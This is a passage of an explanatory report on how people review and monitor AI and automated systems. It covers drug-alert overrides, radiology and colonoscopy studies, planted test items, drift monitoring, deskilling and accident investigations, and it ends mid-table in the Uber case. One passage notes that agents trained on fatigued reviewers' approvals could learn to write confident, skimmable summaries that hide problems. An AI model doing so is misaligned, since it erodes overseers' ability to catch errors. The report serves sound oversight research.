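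Judges are supposed to provide a second check, but they may rely on the same score. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness.

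Staff sometimes accept the software's results without trusting it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics suggesting that advisers in the Polish employment service described earlier changed just under 1 in 100 of the categories the algorithm assigned. But in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the system useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. Advisers were short of time, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

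Prison staff in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said that staff reached the same result as the software in at least 95% of cases, which is about as often as the Spanish police agree with their own software. In a 2014 evaluation, however, RisCanvi had rated 43% of the inmates who did not reoffend as medium or high risk.

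The prison service has since adjusted the software, partly to reduce false alarms. But with an error rate like 2014's, staff who changed 5% of the results could have removed only a small share of the false alarms.

### Hospital staff who dismiss most warnings

Doctors who prescribe drugs electronically often override software warnings about allergies or dangerous drug combinations. Staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million such alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

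The quickest way to get back to work is to approve a coding agent's requests or override drug alerts. Someone who had stopped reading them could therefore have a very high approval rate for the requests or a very high override rate for the alerts.

Frequent overrides can also be reasonable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug combinations in American primary care and found that prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other sampled overrides put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so their colleagues may have made better choices.

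Records from German breast screening give a more direct measure of what reviewers add. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women for whom at least one of two radiologists used AI software. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. The radiologist read the images first, and if they found nothing but the software rated the images highly suspicious, it displayed a warning. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48%), and 204 of the women whose warnings were accepted turned out to have cancer. Nobody knows how many of the rejected warnings were also correct.

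The software also tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still had doubts about some of these, and clinics recalled 1,905 of the women for more tests. Twenty of them had cancer and 1,885 did not. On these figures, human review of the "normal" results reduces total harm only if a missed cancer does more than about 94 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall. The ratio is approximate, partly because some of the radiologists had not seen the software's tag.

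Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The difference could reflect complacency, but the tagged images were probably easier to read. Reading times without the software would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure them.

Human review of head scans appears to work very well in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*. Radiologists working with the software detected 98.9% of bleeds, compared with 95.9% for the software alone. They raised false alarms on 0.17% of scans without a bleed, compared with 12.65% for the software alone. The radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software found all 12 that the radiologists missed.

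The benefit was less clear in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, where radiologists could choose whether to use software that detects fractures. They found 37 fractures that the software missed but overlooked 57 that it found. Their overall accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.1% for the software.

In both studies, either the radiologist or the software found every bleed or fracture that the researchers counted. This result calls for some caution, because a hospital that looks for mistakes mainly where the two disagree will overlook the mistakes they both make, which are the ones that review has failed to catch.

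### What reviewers say about themselves

Surveys also provide evidence about review at work, but people may not describe their own behaviour accurately. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with the help of AI. Two (3.1%) said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and 33 (50.8%) said they trusted it when it agreed. One-third of the radiologists said the time they lost to false alarms outweighed the benefits.

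The radiologists in the German study accepted nearly half of the warnings that contradicted their own reading, whereas the first answer, taken literally, means that the software would hardly ever change a radiologist's mind. The people and the tool were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of what reviewers do.

Surveys about training and checking have similar limits. An employee who says they check AI outputs may verify every figure or only glance at the page, and they usually know which answer their employer would prefer. An employee who reports having had AI training may have watched a ten-minute video or taken a 20-hour course. Surveys can show that staff have had no training, but not whether trained staff catch more errors.

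### Planted test items

An employer can measure reviewers more directly by planting known errors in their ordinary work, as airport security does. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of *d*. To estimate *f*, the employer also needs outputs known to be right.

Measuring one reviewer's accuracy takes many test items. If a reviewer catches 16 errors out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, with one planted error in every 100, would need 40 working days to see 20 test items and 200 days to see 100. Combining results across a department is faster. Anthropic's test used one item per person, which gives a fairly precise rate for the group (roughly 12% to 16%) but almost no information about any individual.

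Planting errors at a higher rate produces results sooner but exposes reviewers to more errors than they would normally see. If the software is wrong on 2% of scans, adding one planted error per 100 scans raises the number of wrong outputs by about half. Reviewers may then stay more alert, which is useful but makes the result a poor guide to how they would do without the planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues call these test items "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch to another task or get more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to concentrate on spotting the tests.

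### Agents that support their reviewers

Approval fatigue could also affect how future agents behave. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals could teach agents to write more summaries like that. Problems would then be even harder for reviewers to notice.

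To prevent this, they want developers to ask reviewers for fewer and better decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present its changes together instead of asking about each one. Developers could specify in advance what the agent may do without permission, and let software check anything that does not need human judgment. At high-stakes moments, the agent could ask the reviewer what assumption the approval depends on.

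Other proposals are for the deployer, which could require breaks, share long reviews among several people, and have staff regularly do the task without AI. It could also drop targets that reward volume and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when an output is approved. Logs could provide early warnings, for example if reviewers spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

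Mitchell and colleagues drew these proposals from earlier research and did not test them together. Presenting work in batches fits Anthropic's finding that users object to plans far more often than to single requests. Breaks would probably help less, because few testers stopped the dangerous command even early in a session. Review times can mislead, as the German reading times show. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view first, but this had no clear benefit in the heart-sound experiment.

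One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns but have to authorise the actions an agent takes, often while a long plan is already under way. Anthropic's records show that experienced users change how they supervise, but not whether they prevent more harm.

### Three months of reviewing AI chats

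Reviewers may also lose interest in the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and wrote feedback on it. The tutors were on the loop, because the students had already received the answers.

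The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since they had taken the job to help students. The tutors also didn't know exactly how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had considered something a problem in one chat but not in another. Even attentive reviewers cannot catch errors consistently if their own standard for what counts as an error keeps changing.

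In the ninth week, the researchers changed the tutors' software so that tutors could choose which kinds of conversation to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and most felt more competent afterwards.

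Faas and colleagues did not count how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so their study describes the work but does not measure how well it protected students. The study covered eight tutors on one course, so it also cannot show how common these problems are. The tutors' main complaint was about how their feedback was used, which a better screen could not fix. The researchers applied the feedback only once because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality before letting it change the assistant regularly. After 12 weeks, one tutor was still asking whether anyone would use their reviews to improve the assistant.

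## Measurements over time of model performance and human skill

A hospital can test an AI system and its reviewers carefully and find a year later that the results no longer hold. Drift may have made the system less accurate, and deskilling may have made the reviewers worse at catching its errors. Maintenance is meant to deal with drift, and continued practice with deskilling. Hospitals usually judge a system's accuracy against the work of skilled staff, so deskilling can also make drift harder to detect.

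### How drift begins

During training, a model learns which patterns in past data went with which outcomes. A fixed model then keeps applying those patterns, whether or not they still fit. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists changes in patients, equipment, clinical practice, record coding, disease prevalence and workflow among the causes of drift. The head-scan software could start to drift in several ways:

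- The hospital begins to treat more elderly patients, whose scans show more of the calcium deposits that the software mistakes for blood.
- A new scanner produces grainier images than those the software learned from.
- Staff change how they label scans, so some head scans no longer reach the software.
- The provider releases an update that flags only the most suspicious regions, which reduces false alarms but misses more small bleeds.

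The people who make these changes may have good reasons for them and may not know that they affect the software. Some systems also keep learning after release, so their behaviour can change even when nobody has installed anything. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* recommends separate update controls for these systems.

Software can detect some changes by comparing recent inputs with older ones, but other changes affect what an input means. Suppose a model has learned to associate a certain blood test with serious illness because doctors order it only when they are worried. If the hospital starts giving the test to everyone on admission, the model will overestimate many patients' risk. Monitoring software could show that the test had become more common, but someone would have to compare the predictions with patients' outcomes to learn how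 much accuracy had fallen.

A bad month may also be due to chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a system for diagnosing COVID-19 that hospital staff monitored for 19 weeks after its release. The system's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was about 0.70 overall but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 from one period to another. Someone who compared only the best period with the worst could have reported a serious decline.

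### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis-warning model from Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes how the model performed when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* calls far below the advertised performance. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

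Together these percentages imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, which gives the following results per 1,000 stays.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

Doctors and nurses received about eight alerts for each correct one, and the model gave no warning for two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. It had been in routine use without anyone recognising how badly it performed. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a model's accuracy across a whole population. A doctor who treated 20 patients with sepsis in a year would see the model flag about seven of them. Even a doctor who kept count could conclude only that the true detection rate was plausibly between 18% and 57%.

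This test does not show that the model's performance drifted, because it did not measure how well the model worked when these hospitals first switched it on. The model may never have suited their patients. To tell the two explanations apart, the hospitals would have needed to measure its performance at the start.

The same figures show how a change in patients can make a model less useful even if the model works as before. Suppose sepsis becomes half as common, at 33 cases per 1,000 stays, while the model still detects 33% of cases and gives no alert for 83% of the other patients. It would then give 11 correct alerts and 164 false ones, so only about 6% of alerts would be right. The total number of alerts would fall only from 181 to 175, so a maintainer who counted only alerts would probably miss the problem.

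### How many hospitals test their models

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 American hospitals. In 2025, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, and 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, as a sepsis model does.

Among hospitals that used such models, the share that evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that checked all or most for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use, and 79% monitored at least some. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mistakenly gives 58.1% as the share that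 did any monitoring.

These figures look better than the accounts of radiology AI running unmonitored after deployment. This may be partly because the survey covered models built into patient record systems, while hospitals often buy imaging software separately. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and one that ran a single accuracy check could answer the same way as one that checks every week. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that most hospitals with monitoring lacked continuous drift detection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that rural hospitals and those serving poor areas evaluated their models less often than well-resourced health systems did.

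By comparison, there is plenty of guidance on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care and found that 16 emphasised maintenance and monitoring.

### What a maintainer does

A maintainer first needs a baseline record of how the system performs in this hospital before staff rely on it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict complications after surgery, recommends a silent trial, in which the system runs on live patient data but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Hiding the output also makes the measurement more accurate, because doctors who act on an alert may give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, and the record will then show a useful alert as a false alarm.

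After launch, the maintainer compares new results with the baseline. Some measures are available at once, such as the number of alerts, the share of missing data and the range of values from each scanner or laboratory. Accuracy takes longer to measure because someone first has to establish the right answers. If the head-scan software detected 80% of bleeds at the start and now detects 70%, the maintainer would need about 140 scans with confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a conventional statistical test. If 5% of scans show a bleed, that means about 2,700 scans, or 55 days for a department that reads 50 a day. During that time, the software would miss about 14 more bleeds than it would have at its original detection rate.

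The maintainer also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. A hospital that checks ten measures each week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get a false alarm about every two weeks, and the maintainer can tire of them just as a reviewer tires of permission requests.

When an alarm looks genuine, the maintainer can check what changed shortly before it, compare results by scanner, ward and type of patient, and ask a radiologist to reread a sample of scans. The right response depends on the cause:

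- If the model still ranks patients correctly but gives risks that are too high or too low, the maintainer can recalibrate it. For example, if only 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk fall ill, an adjusted model would show 10% for them.
- If it no longer ranks patients correctly, recalibration will not help, because everyone stays in the same order. The developer has to retrain the model on newer data.
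- If performance dropped after an update, the hospital can return to the previous version.
- If the software fails only on images from one scanner, the hospital can stop using it for those images.
- If the cause is unknown and patients could come to harm, the hospital should switch the software off until someone finds it.

Recalibration would not have fixed the sepsis model, because its AUC of 0.63 means it ranked patients poorly. Some models need no adjustment. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reports that adapting a model called PERISCOPE to a new hospital improved its accuracy there, while another, GloSSI, remained fairly stable in new places. A fixed rule such as retraining every year would therefore waste effort on some models and leave others inaccurate for months.

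### Failures that need an expert

Automated monitoring is good at finding sudden changes in things a computer can count, but interpreting them usually takes a clinician or someone who knows how the data were produced.

| Event | What monitoring software can show | What an expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory changes its units | Recorded values suddenly double | Whether the patients or only the numbers changed |
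| A new scanner arrives | Images differ from earlier ones | Whether the software misreads them |
| Alerts rise by a third | The number of alerts, by ward and day | Whether an outbreak of infection explains the rise |
| Doctors override more alerts | The override rate | Whether the alerts or the doctors got worse |

An expert can also notice that an alert is correct but useless, such as one that appears an hour after the doctor has started treatment. Many accuracy measures would count that alert as a success. A clinician looking at a patient can recognise a glaring error the first time it happens, while a statistical monitor needs more cases to detect it. But clinicians rarely notice a gradual decline, as the doctors listening to heart sounds showed, so a hospital needs both kinds of check.

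Monitoring can give a false result if reviewers get worse at the same time as the software, or stop looking. Suppose 100 patients have bleeds and the software finds 80 of them. The radiologists confirm those 80 and find 15 of the other 20. The hospital then knows of 95 bleeds and calculates that the software detects 84% of them. A few years later, the radiologists find only 5 of the 20 that the software misses. The hospital now knows of 85 bleeds and calculates a detection rate of 94%. The software appears to have improved, but it has not changed, and the number of patients with an undetected bleed has risen from 5 to 15.

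To avoid this error, a hospital can have radiologists read some scans without seeing the software's answer, or check later records for bleeds that both the radiologists and the software missed. The first method works only if the radiologists can still read scans well unaided.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

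Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

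The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The patients in the second period included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were slightly younger.

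However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the endoscopists had lost no skill. This is difficult to rule out because the records give no reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

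The results from colonoscopies with AI add to that doubt. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because endoscopists who regularly used AI did worse than usual in the comparison group without it. But detection rates with and without AI would also fall if fewer patients had adenomas. The study's data do not show which explanation is right.

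Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, of about 8 and 12 percentage points. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, so they could not check whether the endoscopists had hurried. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

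If the endoscopists did get worse, lack of practice is probably not the reason. In the second period they still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using the software. A change in attention would need a different remedy from a loss of knowledge.

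### Norwegian endoscopists after AI was removed

A later trial had a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

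| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced endoscopists did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced group did better while the AI was on, but its later results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start. Three of the six experienced endoscopists improved between the first and last phases, and three got worse.

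The trial is larger than the Polish study but does not contradict it. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The inexperienced endoscopists reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first and would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The results would not have shown any decline in finding growths smaller than 5 mm.

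The two studies also tested people at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once people no longer have the AI. This is consistent with a change in attention, but their trial did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so it does not show that there was a loss to recover from.

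Other colonoscopy research also suggests that AI does not cause lasting harm to skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after the software was introduced, and the endoscopists who were already best at finding adenomas improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a single study whose result has another plausible explanation, while several other studies found no loss of skill but could have missed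 a moderate one.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had the skill they might lose, people who use AI from the beginning may never develop the relevant skill. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for skill loss because researchers can assign learners at random.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at the same time. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

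The programmers who used AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a difference of 17%. They were also not significantly faster on the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

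Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
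| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who asked only about concepts were almost as fast as those who had the AI write everything, and they learned far more. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been the most interested in learning. To show employers that using AI this way causes trainees to learn more, a trial would have to assign the approaches at random. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and both groups might have forgotten most of the library a month later.

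Other studies of learners have similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking for it, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. They may have been weaker to begin with, but people also asked for help more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Its measure of possible AI use, a pattern in practice records, was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams at elite competitions. Two people can submit the same AI-assisted work even if only one has learned from it, and an unaided test can help show which one did.

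*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI has repeatedly improved people's immediate work but left their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, with large differences depending on how they used it. The paper argues that large-scale erosion of learning would be hard to notice, because the available data measure how much people produce with AI and seldom what they can do without it. It does not claim that such erosion is already happening.

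### Practice without automation

Airlines faced this problem decades before hospitals did. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. A rule it issued that November requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Research was only one reason for the rule, since Congress had ordered better pilot training after a fatal crash.

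Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The pilots took the test only once, so the study does not measure how much skill they had lost, but it suggests that practice should include decisions as well as movements. For example, a radiologist who only traces the outline of a bleed that the software has found gets no practice at finding bleeds, which is the hardest part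 of the job.

None of these studies tested whether a refresher restores a lost skill, or how often people need one. Bainbridge's proposal of a short period of manual work in each shift is sensible, but the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on many days. If the cause was a change in attention, unaided work may do little unless somebody tells people what they missed. A hospital could test this by having all its radiologists read a set of old scans without AI every six months. It would give a randomly chosen half of the radiologists practice with feedback, then compare the two groups at the next test.

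Staff may also use AI in exercises they are supposed to complete unaided. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 25% to 35% of participants used AI although the researchers had told them not to, and explicit warnings did not stop this. The researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance. An employer who asks staff to complete a monthly exercise without AI would probably need to supervise it.

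### Whether losing a skill matters

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm, and some doctors expect diagnosis to go the same way. Emanuel and co-authors argued in a *JAMA* essay that physicians may make a superior AI's results worse, and they predicted that AI could be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030. Medical Economics reports that they list deskilling as one reason doctors may add little to AI. If they are right about a particular task, a hospital gains nothing by paying to preserve a skill that no longer benefits patients.

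They also name colonoscopy among the procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone, so an endoscopist still has to be present. The endoscopist's own ability to spot adenomas matters whenever the software is off or misses something. The colonoscopy figures, taken at face value, give a rough idea of how much it matters. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and the AI is out of order for ten of them. If endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, they would fail to find an adenoma in about 0.6 more patients a year. If they instead did 100 of the colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, and the AI normally raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, they would fail to find an adenoma in about eight more patients.

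On these assumptions, unaided practice on real patients does more harm than the loss of skill it is meant to prevent. The result would change if outages were long, or if endoscopists who had lost skill also did worse with the AI switched on. Recorded examinations and simulators avoid the trade-off because no patient's care depends on the answer, so they are better wherever they are realistic enough.

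A reviewer's skill is harder to do without than an operator's, because reviewers who can no longer recognise a wrong answer cannot reduce the error rate. In that case, the employer would do better to admit that the system works alone and protect people in other ways. The employer would still need some experts who can judge cases independently, to measure drift, supply correct answers for retraining and take over when a maintainer switches the system off. A small group who work without AI much of the time could do this, and other staff would not have to keep the skill at the same level.

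The Polish endoscopists learned their work long before the software existed, and so did most of the doctors who now check AI systems. As these doctors retire, a profession can lose a skill even if no individual gets worse, because their replacements learned with the AI switched on.

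## Investigations of accidents and failures

Statistics on thousands of decisions can show how often reviewers miss errors, but rarely why a particular person missed one. Accident investigators can go through a single failure second by second and establish what the person was supposed to do, what they knew, what they could see, and what they had the power to change.

The evidence in the four cases below varies in quality. Government investigators investigated the aircraft and car cases, and a Michigan state agency reviewed its own fraud findings. The only public evidence on Amazon's March 2026 outages is news reports and the company's denial.

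### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tended to push the aircraft's nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the pilots were on the loop, like a person supervising an AI system.

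The pilots could reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if it still detected the same condition. To stop it completely, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and they then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about the MCAS software, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The software also relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could activate it. A faulty sensor did so on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

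The aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly. Meanwhile, the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots knew they had a problem with the flight controls, but no alert pointed them to the right procedure.

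In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond to such a fault. Boeing assumed they would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. AirlineRatings gives the expected response time as three seconds.

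Boeing tested the fault with pilots in a simulator, but the simulation only moved the stabiliser and left out the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a faulty sensor would also cause. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this rating determined which safety requirements the system had to meet. In terms of the error formula, Boeing assumed a very high *d* and tested it under easier conditions than real pilots would face.

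The day before Flight 610, a different crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft. In a 2020 report, Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe how a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. That pilot may have found the problem easier to see because they were not also flying the aircraft. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches, so the pilots of Flight 610 never learned how the previous crew had dealt with the fault.

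In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the flight manual revised to describe the symptoms and tell pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault. The flight data suggest that they used the switches, but this was not enough, because they also had to control a badly unbalanced aircraft. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the stabiliser motor was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

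The investigators had different tasks and emphasised different causes. The NTSB studied Boeing's assumptions, and its chairman said in an NTSB announcement that the report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots". The House committee's staff blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA supervision. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), and also criticised the airline and the pilots.

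The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they predict how pilots will respond. It also recommended cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. The first recommendation also applies to tests of human review. A hospital might test its radiologists on a quiet afternoon and find that they easily dismiss a false flag. If the fault that causes the false flags also delays scans and sets off other warnings, the test would overestimate how well the radiologists cope.

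### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which put her on the loop. Uber told its safety drivers to keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. They also used a tablet to record unusual events.

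The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account of the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but does not classify her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, so an attentive driver would now have the woman in view | Still looking down |
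| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
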